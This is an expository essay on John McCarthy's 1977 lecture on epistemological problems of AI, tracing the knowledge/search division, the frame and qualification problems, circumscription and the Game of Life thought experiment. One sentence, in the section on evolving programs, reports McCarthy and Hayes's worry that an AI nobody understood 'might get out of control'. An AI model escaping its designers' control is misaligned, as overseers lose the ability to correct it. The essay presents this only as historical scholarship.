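# John McCarthy's "Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence" (1977) and the division between knowledge and search

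## How the division arose, 1958 to 1969

In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, a conference lecture, the American computer scientist John McCarthy (1977) divided the building of an intelligent machine into two problems that researchers could study separately. The epistemological part (from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge) concerns which facts about the world are available to the machine, how to represent them in its memory and which conclusions they permit. The heuristic part concerns how the machine searches among possibilities, matches patterns and decides what to do in reasonable time. Chess is nearly all heuristic, because the rules fit on a page and the difficulty is in choosing among the moves. Getting to the airport requires little search but a great many facts about cars, roads and desks that people don't ordinarily state.

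McCarthy (1927–2011) coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal, invented the programming language LISP and received the 1971 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, according to Stanford News' *Stanford's John McCarthy, seminal figure of artificial intelligence, dies at 84* (2011). He trained as a mathematician and had wanted since his student days at Princeton to build machines that explicitly represent knowledge and reason about it, according to Nilsson's *John McCarthy* (2012), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences.

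### The Advice Taker

McCarthy proposed his first design for such a machine, a program called the Advice Taker, in *Programs with Common Sense*, a 1958 paper for a conference in Teddington, England. Earlier programs that worked with formal languages, such as the Logic Theory Machine of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw, had their problem-solving methods built into the code. McCarthy wanted to be able to improve the Advice Taker's behaviour by giving it new facts, without rewriting it. He explained in *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws* (1963) that he had named the program for this hope.

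McCarthy's long-term aim was a program that learned from experience as well as people do, and he thought a program could learn only the kinds of things it could also be told. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weights it gave to different features of a position, but McCarthy held that no existing scheme could have discovered an abstract principle of the game. He thought a machine would most likely need a fairly simple way to represent such a principle before it could discover one.

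For the language of the facts he turned to logic. Take the sentence "anyone who is outside in the rain gets wet". In first-order logic, the standard formal language of objects, properties and relations, it becomes:

∀p (Person(p) ∧ Raining ∧ Outside(p) → Wet(p))

The sign ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then", so the formula means that for every p, if p is a person and it is raining and p is outside, then p gets wet. The language also has the sign ∃, which means "there exists", and function symbols, so that home(John) can name John's home. "First-order" means that "for all" and "there exists" range only over objects, not over properties. This language appeals to programmers because conclusions follow from the form of the sentences alone. Given that Mary is a person, that she is outside and that it is raining, a program can replace p with "Mary" and derive Wet(Mary),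 with no further information about rain.

The Advice Taker was to repeatedly draw immediate conclusions from a list of premises, and whenever one of the conclusions was a command, obey it and start again. McCarthy worked through the example of a man who is sitting at his desk at home and wants to go to the airport. The premises include at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home) and that home and the airport are both in the county. Home is walkable, the county is drivable, and a general rule allows a person to walk between two places in a walkable area. Together these imply that the man can walk to the car, that he will then be at the car, that he can drive from there to the airport, and that doing both in sequence will achieve his goal. The last line of the derivation is a command to walk from the desk to the car.

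That took seventeen premises. McCarthy said he had no complete answer to how the program should pick those seventeen out of everything in its memory, or how the deduction should proceed once it had them. He called both of these questions of heuristic. He sketched a filing scheme in which the goal of getting somewhere would lead the program to rules stored under that heading, and he meant to write the search rules in the same language as the facts. So the 1958 design contained both knowledge and search but did not yet separate them.

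The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel responded at the conference that the paper belonged in a Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. He said it contained many unclear "philosophical, or pseudo-philosophical assumptions", but he lacked the time to discuss them and attacked the airport example instead. McCarthy had assumed that "at" is transitive, so if the man is at the desk and the desk is at home, the man is at home. Bar-Hillel pointed out that if "at" means something like "in the immediate neighbourhood of", the rule is false, because applying it repeatedly would show that everything is next to everything else. A machine might still reach true conclusions from false premises, but it would be bad advice to let it do so habitually.

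Bar-Hillel's complaint here was that McCarthy had not settled what his facts meant. It did not concern search, and a better deduction routine would not have resolved it. Nilsson observed that developing the half-baked idea occupied McCarthy's research life and a good part of the later literature.

In his 1963 memo, McCarthy was already working on the knowledge half alone. His example was a monkey in a room with a box in the corner and bananas hanging out of reach. McCarthy described the scene in seven statements and proved from them, together with general axioms about causes and abilities, that the monkey can eventually have the bananas. He called the question of how a monkey does or might find the solution the heuristic problem, and he declined to discuss it.

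### Intelligence in two parts

Patrick Hayes was a graduate student in Edinburgh when he read one of McCarthy's early Stanford memos. When McCarthy visited the following year, Hayes got thirty minutes to ask him questions. According to Hayes's account in *A special event in honor of John McCarthy* (Commonsense 2007), that conversation led to an invitation to Stanford, where a series of meetings led to a joint paper.

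In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) presented their work partly as an answer to Bar-Hillel's remark about philosophical presuppositions. They admitted to having them, arguing that anyone who sets out to build a generally intelligent program takes on philosophical commitments, and they listed eight. Among them are that the physical world exists and already contains intelligent machines, namely people; that common sense and science are both approximately right about this world; and that any theory of knowledge too vague to guide the writing of a program that seeks knowledge must be rejected. This answers Bar-Hillel's general complaint better than his particular one, though the 1969 formalism does include a relation "in", for which transitivity is much safer, since whatever is in a box that is in a room is also in the room.

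McCarthy and Hayes then defined an entity as intelligent if it has an adequate model of the world, is clever enough to answer a wide variety of questions from that model, can get more information when it needs it, and can carry out the tasks its goals demand and its body permits. On this definition, they wrote, intelligence has two parts. The epistemological part is a representation of the world in a form such that the solutions of problems *follow from* the facts in it. The heuristic part is the mechanism that uses the information to solve the problem and decide what to do. A solution can follow logically from a set of facts whether or not anyone has found it, so one can ask whether the facts suffice without first saying how to find the proof.

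McCarthy and Hayes acknowledged that the definition rested on introspection. They accepted that people might only think they use facts, and that something might behave intelligently without being organised this way. They still regarded machines that manipulate facts as "the best bet".

McCarthy and Hayes judged that most work so far had gone into the heuristic part. The field's achievements were programs that played chess and checkers, proved theorems, integrated expressions and identified chemical compounds from laboratory data. The most ambitious attempt at generality was Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, which treated every problem as one of turning one symbolic expression into another by fixed rules. Newell and Simon had expressed a fair variety of problems in this form, but some so awkwardly that the program could handle only small examples. McCarthy and Hayes took this as a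 sign that a general search method does not make up for a poor representation.

They described two imaginary programs to show what work on the other half would look like. The first, the reasoning program, is the Advice Taker again. It looks for a strategy that it can prove will reach its goal, and carries it out if it finds one. The second, the Missouri program, has the motto "Show me". A human experimenter gives it the steps of a proof, and it checks each one without doing any search of its own. When the steps establish that it ought to perform some action, it performs it.

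By design, the experimenter supplies all the cleverness. If no one, however ingenious and patient, can give the Missouri program a valid proof that walking to the car and driving will get it to the airport, the fault must lie in the facts or the language, because the program does no searching. McCarthy and Hayes granted that the problems of knowledge and search interact in a complete reasoning program, but they claimed that the epistemological part can fail by itself and that a researcher can detect the failure.

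### Three kinds of adequacy

Whether a representation is good enough depends on its purpose, which McCarthy and Hayes illustrated with the example of a gas. Physicists think of a gas as a vast number of particles moving in space, and they derive its thermal, electrical and optical properties from that picture. Yet nobody determines the position and velocity of even one molecule in a given sample. People know the sample's pressure and temperature instead.

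McCarthy and Hayes called a representation *metaphysically adequate* if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts that interest us. A picture of the world as interacting particles meets this standard. A representation is *epistemologically adequate* for a given person or machine if it can be used in practice to express the facts which that person or machine actually has. The particle picture is not adequate in this sense. It cannot in practice express "John is at home", because someone who knows that John is at home does not know where his particles are. Ordinary English is adequate for the things people tell one another in English, but not for what a person knows about how to recognise a particular face.

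A representation has the third kind of adequacy, *heuristic adequacy*, if its language can express the reasoning steps that the solver actually goes through. McCarthy and Hayes called this idea tentative and said little more about it. In 1977 McCarthy redefined both heuristic and epistemological adequacy in terms of what a program could achieve.

The philosopher Aaron Sloman did not accept that a logical language could meet the second standard. In his contribution to Commonsense 2007, he recalled that the paper's strong claims had provoked him into a reply in 1971. He argued that logic was powerful but insufficient, and that an intelligent system would also need representations that work more like pictures, in which relations between the parts stand for relations between the things depicted.

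McCarthy and Hayes applied the same standard to probability. Several people had suggested handling uncertainty by attaching a probability to every sentence. McCarthy and Hayes agreed that the language would eventually need to talk about the probabilities of events, but they objected to attaching one to every sentence. It was unclear how to assign a number to a sentence containing "for all" or "there exists" that would match people's degree of conviction. The information needed to assign the numbers is also not ordinarily available. Most people know that dogs chase cats, for example, but hardly anyone could give the probability. A formalism that *required* such numbers would therefore be epistemologically inadequate, because it would exclude facts that people do have. This is a good argument when a designer must supply the numbers by hand. It is weaker when a machine can estimate them from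 data, a case that McCarthy and Hayes did not discuss.

### Situations and the frame problem

Airport trips and telephone calls involve change, so the language needed a way to describe it. In the 1969 paper, a *situation* is the complete state of the universe at an instant. No one can describe a situation completely, and a program has only some facts about it. A *fluent* is anything that can vary from one situation to another, such as whether it is raining or where John is. Situations can also be hypothetical. A man deciding whether to sell his car for $250 considers the situation that would follow the sale, even if he keeps the car.

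McCarthy and Hayes wrote result(p, σ, s) for the situation that results when person p carries out action or strategy σ in situation s. The 1977 lecture uses a shorter form, s′ = result(e, s), where e is any event. A typical law is that if a person in situation s is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in result(opening the safe with that key, s). One can describe a whole plan by putting one "result" inside another, and then try to prove what situation it leads to.

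McCarthy and Hayes found that their formalism failed on a two-step plan, in which a man who wants to talk to another person looks up the number in the telephone book and then dials it. The premises are that he has the book and a telephone, that the other person is listed in the book and is at home, that looking up a listed number gives him the number, and that dialling the number of someone who is at home starts a conversation. These premises do not prove that the plan will work, because they establish that he has the telephone and that the other person is at home only before he opens the book, not afterwards.

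The Missouri program would expose this kind of failure, since no amount of ingenuity can supply the missing step. McCarthy and Hayes repaired it by adding a statement that looking up a number leaves those two facts as they were, and admitted that the repair was ad hoc. It also scales badly, because n actions and m fluents (facts that can change) might require m × n such statements. Ten actions and twenty fluents might require 200, nearly all of them things no person would think of saying.

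McCarthy and Hayes gave the name "frame problem" to the problem of expressing what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. The name comes from one of their proposed solutions, in which a programmer would attach a set of fluents to a "frame" and describe each action only by the fluents it changes. The rest would be presumed to stay the same, just as assigning a new value to one variable in a program leaves the others alone. But they saw that things that change independently in some circumstances depend on each other in others. For example, moving a box moves whatever is inside it. They also suggested carrying every fact forward and then repairing any contradictions, or letting the program reason about what "normally" happens. They had not worked out any of these proposals, and they judged their whole formalism to be "far from epistemological adequacy".

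### The route they declined

McCarthy and Hayes acknowledged that one might avoid all this labour and get artificial intelligence without understanding it, by mutating computer programs in a suitably demanding environment and letting intelligence evolve, as in natural selection. The method had had no substantial success. Lawrence Fogel had evolved machines with fewer than ten internal states to predict the next symbol in quite simple sequences. R. M. Friedberg had tried random mutations of computer programs and ran into a difficulty that McCarthy had raised in 1958, that a small and sensible change in behaviour, such as learning one new fact, often cannot be made by a small change in the code.

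Still, they thought that evolution might work, but it seemed to them "a dangerous procedure", because if the designer did not understand how such a program came to be intelligent, the program "might get out of control". They gave this danger only one sentence. They preferred their own approach, which was to build intelligence by first understanding what it is, and they expected it to succeed sooner.

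## The 1977 lecture and its nine open problems

McCarthy returned to the division eight years later, in a lecture at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 22 to 25 August 1977 (IJCAI, *Proceedings of the Fifth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, 1977). Several drafts of the lecture survive because the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory copied its computer files to magnetic tape about once a week (Online Archive of California, *Guide to the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory Records*). He was franker about the limits of the division in the drafts than in print.

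### The drafts of June 1977

In *Epistemological Problems of Cognology* (1977), a draft he filed on 22 June, McCarthy proposed a new name for artificial intelligence. He estimated that 95 per cent of the field's work was engineering (making a program perform to a specification) and 5 per cent was science (the study of a natural phenomenon). He thought the split should be about 75 to 25, and that "cognology" would at least sound like the name of a science. He had dropped the word by the time the lecture was printed.

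He also linked the knowledge half of the problem to forecasting, since how long people expect human-level AI to take depends largely on which obstacles they can see. Even if they could estimate the time needed to solve each one, they would have only a lower bound unless they were sure they had listed every important problem. McCarthy had seen epistemological problems as major obstacles since 1958 and was disappointed that so few people worked on them. He and Erik Sandewall had announced a special issue of the field's main journal on the subject but received too few relevant papers to justify it.

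The knowledge available for solving a problem is usually partial. A chess player knows the position and the effect of every move, but someone who wants to persuade another person to share a file does not know that person's state of mind, exactly what the file contains, or any precise law of how people respond to arguments. McCarthy's best example in the draft is a cup of coffee that spills on a table with papers on it. With a controlled experiment, a good computer and six months for programming, one could use the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, to calculate rather precisely which papers are in danger. But a person who looks at the table needs less than a second to get a fairly good idea of which papers to grab. McCarthy called this knowledge "common sense hydrodynamics" and wanted to express it in a form that a program could use. He thought the equations could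 still be useful, because researchers might derive better rules of thumb from them, and training could turn those rules into reflexes.

The equations fail in this emergency because nobody has measured the spill, which is an epistemological failure, and because the calculation would take too long, which is a heuristic one. McCarthy admitted in the same draft that the separation "can only be partial", but he left this admission out of the printed lecture. A program may need facts about search methods to work out which one to use. The right method for handling facts also depends on what kinds of facts there are, and how to represent them is both an epistemological and a heuristic question.

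### Four reasons for separating the parts

In print, McCarthy gave four reasons for studying the epistemological part alone. Many different tasks raise the same questions about what an observer can find out and what follows from it. One set of answers could support many different search methods. AI is a very difficult scientific problem, so it helps to find any part that researchers can work on separately. Common knowledge is also hard to formalise, and existing programs handled only special cases, which avoided this difficulty.

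The second reason promises the most, but the June admission weakens it. If the choice of representation is partly a heuristic matter, facts written down without considering search may work poorly with some search methods. McCarthy partly answered this problem by distinguishing the facts from the form in which a program stores them. He relied on that distinction in his test of whether a theory contains enough knowledge and in his remarks on logic.

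### The robot test

The test concerns an imaginary robot with a database of sentences. The database starts with the theory under test, a set of general sentences about some class of phenomena. Whatever the robot's sensors detect enters the database as further sentences. A program may add other sentences only if they follow logically from those already there. Whenever "I should emit output X now" appears in the database, the robot emits X, which might be a movement of its arm.

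A database usually permits many deductions, so a program has to choose which ones to make. A theory is epistemologically inadequate if no program, however fast, could reach the goal through the permitted deductions. A theory that passes this test is still heuristically inadequate if no program running at a reasonable speed could reach the goal with any representation of the facts.

Suppose the robot's goal is to stay dry, and its theory consists of one rule: if it is raining, and I am outside, and action X would keep the rain off me, then I should emit output X now. The sensors add "it is raining" and "I am outside". Nothing in the database implies that any particular action would keep the rain off, so the program cannot derive what to do, even on a computer a billion times as fast. If someone adds the sentence "opening my umbrella would keep the rain off me", the program can derive the command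 to open the umbrella almost at once.

Now suppose the robot has the rules of chess, a position, and a rule that it should play any move that forces a win within the next twenty turns, ten for each side. If there is such a move, the theory implies which one it is, and a fast enough program could find it by checking every line of play. With about thirty legal moves at each turn, there are 30²⁰ lines, or roughly 3.5 × 10²⁹. At a billion lines a second, the search would take about 11 trillion years. The program has all the facts it needs and fails only because it is too slow.

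The program's failure does not prove that the theory is heuristically inadequate, because a better program might find the move after checking a tiny fraction of the lines. Heuristic inadequacy is hard to establish because it is a claim about every possible program. It is easier to show that a fact is missing, by describing a world in which every sentence in the database is true and the desired conclusion is false. For the robot in the rain, this could be a world in which umbrellas leak.

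McCarthy had changed the meaning of both terms since 1969. Epistemological adequacy had meant that a representation could express the facts a person or machine actually has, and heuristic adequacy had meant that a language could express the solver's reasoning steps. In 1977 both depend on whether some program can reach a goal. The robot in the rain has a language that can express the fact that umbrellas keep off rain, so the language is not at fault by the 1969 standard, but the theory omits that fact and fails the 1977 test. Conversely, a theory could be adequate for a narrow goal even if its language could express very little of what the robot has observed.

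The arbitrarily fast program, like the human experimenter in the Missouri program of 1969, serves to rule out poor search as the cause of a failure. But the definition has a gap. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so a theory that contained one would imply "I should emit output X now" for every X, and some program would happen to derive only the useful commands. To exclude such theories, the test needs a further condition, such as that the theory's sentences are true. McCarthy did not state one, and requiring true sentences would have been awkward for him, because he says later in the lecture that AI will need imprecise and even inconsistent theories until someone discovers the fundamental structure of the world.

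### Three questions about logic

The robot in the test reasons with sentences of logic, but McCarthy did not conclude that a practical robot should do so. He distinguished three questions that are easy to confuse.

One question is whether first-order logic is a suitable language for *studying* what a machine needs to know. McCarthy thought it was, and he used it for this purpose throughout the lecture.

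Whether a program should *store* its knowledge as logical sentences is a separate question, and McCarthy thought the answer varied. Sentences are easy to communicate, can be combined to reach new conclusions, and keep their meaning in many contexts. But they take up more room than other forms, and acting on them is slow. At the opposite extreme, an engineer can build the information into hardware. In between are machine code, languages such as LISP, and MICROPLANNER, in which the programmer states facts much as in logic but also specifies how the program should use them. Forms closer to hardware are faster but less general. McCarthy expected a large system to need several of these forms, sometimes for the same piece of information. For example, a ball player keeps his eye on the ball by habit, but he also knows the rule as a sentence and can pass it on as advice.

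McCarthy compared using logic as a programming language to the dog walking on its hind legs in Samuel Johnson's joke. People were so impressed to see it done at all that they did not ask for it to be done well.

The slowness of theorem-proving programs is therefore evidence against using logic to store knowledge or write programs, but not against using it as a language for finding out which facts a task requires.

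### Nine things no program could express

McCarthy's list of open problems starts with the most general case, a robot among people. He then sets difficulties aside one at a time, hoping to reach a class of problems he thinks he can solve.

**Other people's goals.** If a plan needs other people's cooperation or must overcome their opposition, the robot may have to discover what they want and predict what they will do to get it. Bargaining makes this harder because game theory often does not determine a single outcome. In many dealings, though, it is enough to treat people as machines with known responses. A shop clerk will hand over goods for their price, and a professor will give a grade that fits the work's quality. Both might consider it an invasion of privacy if a customer or student tried to exploit their personal goals.

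**Acquiring knowledge.** Even if people are treated as machines, the robot has to reason about what they know. An airline clerk, for example, knows the flight times and will give them to anyone who asks. The robot can use a telephone number just by dialling it, but it may have to combine an answer to "How can I get in touch with Mike?" with other facts before it can act. People also plan around knowledge they do not have yet. An experienced traveller who has to change planes rarely asks in advance how to get from one gate to the other, because he is confident he can find out at the airport.

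**Concurrent events.** McCarthy thought the most difficult unsolved problem was how to state the effects of events that happen at the same time. The situation formula, s′ = result(e, s), works best when events come one after another. It is much less clear how to use it for "raining until the reservoir overflows", or for the question of where a man's train was when someone wanted to call him. Computer scientists had begun to prove that systems of parallel processes meet their specifications, but their proofs relied on exact descriptions of each process. A robot seldom has such a description of what else is happening in the world. McCarthy also noted that existing programs, such as Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which followed English instructions about toy blocks, were built on the assumption that events happen one at a time. To handle concurrent events, SHRDLU's programmers would have to rebuild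 it rather than just add facts. McCarthy later decided that the original formalism could handle more of these cases than he had supposed, because its rules seldom excluded other events in the meantime.

**Space and shape.** Existing programs could usually record that block A was on block B, but not where on B it was, how much room it left for other blocks, or whether A could stick out over the edge to make more room. English can describe a cube precisely, but for less regular shapes, such as faces, it does little better than the programs.

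**Objects and their images.** A camera or an eye receives a flat image of a solid object. People think of the object as distinct from its appearances, and people blind from birth can discuss solid objects with sighted people in the same language. McCarthy wanted a formalism that treated an object as an instance of a three-dimensional pattern, and each view as a projection of that pattern, altered by lighting and by anything blocking the view.

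**Materials and parts.** People make objects by shaping materials or assembling other objects, and they can take them apart, cut them up or destroy them. McCarthy said only that nobody had yet described what people know about these relations.

**Cause and ability.** A robot must be able to express that one event caused another, or that a person can do something. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes had defined ability by a person's position in a system of causes, regardless of what goes on inside the person. McCarthy still thought this was correct, but he now called it only metaphysically adequate because it gave no way to express what people know about their own and others' abilities.

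The **frame problem** is the problem of saying what an event leaves unchanged. McCarthy added that the answer depends on how one describes the world. Suppose a cup stands on a table and someone pushes the table across the room. If the program records each object's position in the room, both positions change. If it records the cup's position relative to the table, only the table's position changes. A general rule that "everything else stays the same" is therefore incomplete until someone has chosen the coordinates. McCarthy also complained that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, had confused matters by using the word "frame" for familiar patterns that situations fit.

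The last problem on the list, the **qualification problem**, is how to state a rule about an action's effect when no one can list everything that might prevent it. McCarthy suspected that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem.

### The missionaries' boat

McCarthy illustrated the qualification problem with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The puzzle does not explain how people use boats to cross rivers, so the solver has to supply that knowledge. A simple version of the missing knowledge is that if people get into a boat at one point on the shore, the boat is propelled to another point, and they get out, they will be at the second point.

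This rule is false if taken strictly, because a rowing boat may have a leak or no oars. One can add these exceptions, but a critic can always think of another. McCarthy's example was a diesel boat whose exhaust stack is struck square by a cow turd dropped by a passing hawk. A program could instead have the rule that a boat will carry people across *unless something prevents it*. That rule is safe, but the program can use it only after establishing that nothing prevents the crossing, and the puzzle does not include that fact either.

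In the robot test, a robot using the strict rule can act, but its theory is false, while a robot using the safe rule may have a true theory but never derives a command to get into the boat. More speed would not help in either case. McCarthy therefore proposed circumscription, a new method of reasoning that would let the program *conjecture* that nothing stands in the way. He admitted that he had not yet fully shown how to reduce the frame problem to this one.

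### How much the list claims

McCarthy's working notes, filed on 23 June 1977, contain a list of problems that partly overlaps with the printed one, and he made a stronger claim for it than he did in print. He contended that at least the problems listed in the notes "must be solved" before anyone could achieve human-level AI. He thought the list was probably incomplete, but that solving those problems might well make very powerful programs possible.

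In the printed lecture, McCarthy said instead that most *present* formalisms were epistemologically inadequate for general intelligence, and that they would fail to achieve enough goals no matter how fast they ran. The claim in the notes would need a much stronger argument, because it covers every possible route to human-level AI. The lecture supports the printed claim quite well for space and concurrent events, where McCarthy could point to ordinary facts that existing programs had no way to represent. But he exaggerated when he explained the inadequacy by saying that researchers had not even attacked these problems, since he and Hayes had spent part of their 1969 paper on the frame problem.

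### A physicist inside the Game of Life

McCarthy ended the lecture by proposing to test theories of knowledge in a universe much simpler than ours, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It is played on an unlimited grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours among the eight around it becomes live. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and every other cell dies or stays dead. These rules are the only physical laws of the Life universe, yet some patterns of cells work as general-purpose computers and can build copies of themselves.

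One could therefore, in principle, build a computer out of Life cells, give it ways to sense and affect the rest of the grid, and program it to investigate its world. It might eventually theorize that its fundamental physics is the Game of Life. McCarthy proposed to judge theories of knowledge by whether they would allow the computer to reach this conclusion from its experiments. A theory that failed in such a simple universe would surely not be good enough for ours. He had already outlined the general idea in *Models of Epistemological Systems*, a February 1977 draft about robots that live in a grid of cells. There he compared it to how mathematicians study a formal system from outside, where they can prove what the system can establish.

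The experiment proved hard even to set up. In his notes *Gedanken Experiments with Life World Physicists* (1983), McCarthy observed that a Life computer can fairly easily act on its world, for example with a "glider gun", a pattern that fires a stream of small moving patterns, but that sensing is harder. He compared it to living in a world where machine guns are the only means of sending information, because a collision with a random pattern is likely to destroy the physicist. He considered surrounding the physicist with a shield that would report its own damage, or letting it retreat and build new shield faster than the old one wore away. Failing that, physicists might survive only in unusually regular Life worlds, whose regularity might hide the underlying physics.

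A physicist might fail this test even if its theory of knowledge is sound. In *Ding an sich* (1988), a message to an AI mailing list, McCarthy wrote that there was no reason to expect a theorem guaranteeing that a Life physicist could discover its physics. Someone could program a Life computer to simulate a second universe containing another computer. If that inner computer could observe only the simulated universe, it would have no evidence about Life. McCarthy was more hopeful in *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility* (2004), where he wrote that Life's physicists could discover their physics or at least conjecture it.

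*Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025) describes a network of logic gates that learned to reproduce the rules of Life perfectly. The learned circuit had 336 active gates out of a possible 3,199, and it also worked on a larger grid than the one used in training. But the network received the state of each cell and its neighbours directly, whereas McCarthy's physicist would first have to come up with the idea that there are cells.

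The Life example therefore mattered to McCarthy's choice between two kinds of program. In his terms, an *empiricist* program builds only theories that connect its sense data with its actions. A *realist* program looks for facts about a world that exists independently of it, including parts that may never affect it. McCarthy favoured realist programs. He granted in 1977 that a clever enough empiricist program in the Life world would reach an equivalent conclusion: that its experiences are best organised *as if* there were a Life grid and its thoughts took place in one region of it. But he objected that this conclusion was more complicated and less certain than the realist's.

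Taken alone, this argument is modest, since McCarthy concedes that both programs succeed. He went further in *Meta-Epistemology in Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence* (1988), where he suspected that a program restricted to an extreme operationalist language, in which every term must be defined by some procedure of observation or measurement, might be unable even to state the hypothesis that its world is Life. If so, the restriction would prevent the program from making the discovery at all, not just from expressing it more simply. He hoped that someone would prove a theorem to this effect, and said that he had put off publishing on the subject for years hoping to get such results himself, but still had none.

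## Two techniques for everyday reasoning and their fate

McCarthy and Hayes encountered the qualification problem in 1969, before McCarthy gave it that name. Their plan for a telephone call could fail in endless ways, and they listed seven. For instance, the page might be torn out of the telephone book, or the person at the other end might suddenly become incapacitated.

McCarthy and Hayes suggested three new operators, *normally*, *consistent* and *probably*, to avoid listing every exception. The rule would state only that dialling the number of a person who is at home *normally* starts a conversation. The program could then add that the conversation would *probably* take place, provided this was *consistent* with everything it had already accepted. It could not add this if it had accepted that the telephone system was broken and that a broken system prevents conversations. No program can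 check consistency in every case, so they allowed for a weaker version that relied on some particular proof procedure. They warned that these ideas were very tentative and might prove useless.

### Circumscription

In 1977 McCarthy offered circumscription, a way of jumping to conclusions that needs no new operators. It works alongside deduction but is not itself deductive. McCarthy agreed with people who thought that human reasoning was not all deduction, but he disagreed with their conclusion that robots should not use logic.

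Suppose a program knows only that a and b have the property P. Circumscribing P means adding this schema:

φ(a) ∧ φ(b) → ∀x(P(x) → φ(x))

φ stands for any property that the language can express. According to the schema, any property that a and b share belongs to everything that has P. Now let φ(x) be "x is a or x is b". Both a and b have this property, so the left side is true. The right side then becomes "everything that has P is either a or b", so the program conjectures that a and b are the only Ps.

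If the program is given P(c), the left side of the schema becomes φ(a) ∧ φ(b) ∧ φ(c). With the same choice of φ, the program would have to show that c is a or c is b. It can't, so it can no longer derive the old conclusion. It can conclude only that everything with P is a, b or c.

In deduction, a sentence that follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that includes them, because the original proof still holds. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Circumscription lacks it, so it is a form of *nonmonotonic* reasoning, in which new information can force a program to withdraw an earlier conclusion.

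Circumscription can also be described without mentioning proofs. A *model* of some sentences is a possible world in which they are all true. A deduction from the sentences is true in all their models. A conclusion by circumscription is true in all their *minimal* models, in which nothing has P unless it has to. A world in which a, b and d have P is a model of P(a) and P(b), but it isn't minimal, because both sentences would still be true if d didn't have P. A set of sentences may have several minimal models, or none.

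Mathematical induction turns out to be a special case. Suppose the known facts are that 0 is a natural number and that adding 1 to a natural number gives another. Circumscribing "natural number" gives:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x + 1)) → ∀x(Natural(x) → φ(x))

So if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. Using either schema requires finding a suitable φ, just as a proof by induction requires finding the right hypothesis.

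In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy took up a suggestion from Ashok Chandra and Hayes and added to the left side of the schema the condition that everything with φ must also have P. Without this condition, the program can reach a contradiction. Suppose it is given that a and b are different and that at least one of them has P, but not which. It can let φ(x) be "x is a" and conclude that everything with P is a. It can conclude in the same way that everything with P is b. Since something has P, a and b would have to be the same thing. With the condition, the program concludes only that either a is the sole thing with P or b is.

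McCarthy's example of a practical use was moving one block onto another. The move succeeds unless something prevents it, and three things might: one of the objects isn't a block, one of them has something on top of it, or the block to be moved is too heavy. Circumscribing "prevents" yields the conjecture that nothing else could. If the program can also rule out these three, it infers that the move will work. The same method applies to the boat in the missionaries' puzzle, but it requires the language to treat "something wrong with the boat" as a kind of object.

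Some people had suggested using probabilities instead, since it is improbable that there is a bridge nearby or that a sea monster will swallow the boat. McCarthy replied that people settle on the normal interpretation of the puzzle before they think of bridges and sea monsters, let alone assign them probabilities. This is a good point about how people start on a problem, but probabilities could still help them decide afterwards whether to trust the interpretation.

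### Conjectures and the robot test

Circumscription breaks the rules of the robot test described in the same lecture, because its schema is not a logical consequence of what is in the database. McCarthy did not say how to change the test.

The smallest change would be to let the program add the schema itself, since every later step is ordinary deduction. But the program must then also be able to delete the schema and everything derived from it when the sensors report a leak, whereas in the original test the database only grows.

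Deciding which conjectures to allow is harder, because a theory passes if even one program succeeds. A program that is free to circumscribe anything could assume that an uninspected boat is sound. It would get across whenever the boat happened to be sound, and the theory would pass by luck. To avoid this, the theory would have to state what a program may circumscribe and on the basis of which facts. The test would also have to measure how reliably the conjectures turn out to be true, which depends partly on the world and not only on logic.

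Circumscription also blurs the division between knowledge and search. Which conclusions the facts permit is supposed to be an epistemological question, but McCarthy wrote in 1977 that the heuristics of circumscription, meaning when the conjecture is plausible, were "completely unstudied". In 1980 he wrote that a program would need heuristics specific to each subject to decide what to circumscribe and when to take a circumscription back. He also noticed that the results depend on the choice of predicates, so describing a stack of blocks with "on" can lead to different conjectures from describing it with "above".

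Israel (1980), in *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?*, objected that the whole enterprise confused proof theory with epistemology, which is roughly to confuse what one can derive by formal rules with what one has reason to believe. The computer scientist Donald Perlis built on an idea of Israel's to argue that a reasoner who jumps to conclusions and later fixes them will end up with inconsistent beliefs. He concluded that common sense must centrally involve handling inconsistency, which the robot test does not provide for.

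### Two safes, one combination

The other new technique in the lecture concerns knowledge about knowledge. Suppose two safes happen to have the same combination:

combination(safe1) = "45-25-17"

combination(safe2) = "45-25-17"

A programmer might write "Pat knows the combination of the first safe" as knows(pat, combination(safe1)). In first-order logic, one can always replace an expression with another that stands for the same thing. If the two safes have the same combination, the program can therefore derive knows(pat, combination(safe2)), even though Pat may never have heard of the second safe.

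In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes had avoided such conclusions by introducing one special function for a person's idea of a safe's combination and another for a person's idea of a telephone number. They called this ad hoc and expected eventually to have to restrict the replacement of equals by equals. The usual way to do so was to treat "Pat knows" as a modal operator, an expression inside which such replacement is not allowed.

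In 1977 McCarthy found a way to keep the rule. He let the language refer to concepts as well as things, and capitalised their names. *Safe1* is the concept of the first safe, and the function *Combination* takes the concept of a safe to the concept of its combination. What Pat knows is now a concept:

knows(pat, Combination(Safe1))

The two combinations are the same string of digits, but the concept of the first safe's combination is different from the concept of the second's, so one can assert that Combination(Safe1) ≠ Combination(Safe2). The program then cannot substitute one expression for the other, so it no longer draws the false conclusion. A separate relation connects each concept to the thing it denotes, if there is one. Some concepts, such as that of Pegasus, denote nothing.

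McCarthy preferred this to modal logic because an AI system would need operators for knowledge, belief, wanting, necessity and much else, and he expected a logic that combined them all to have extremely complex semantics. He also wanted functions that map physical objects to concepts of them.

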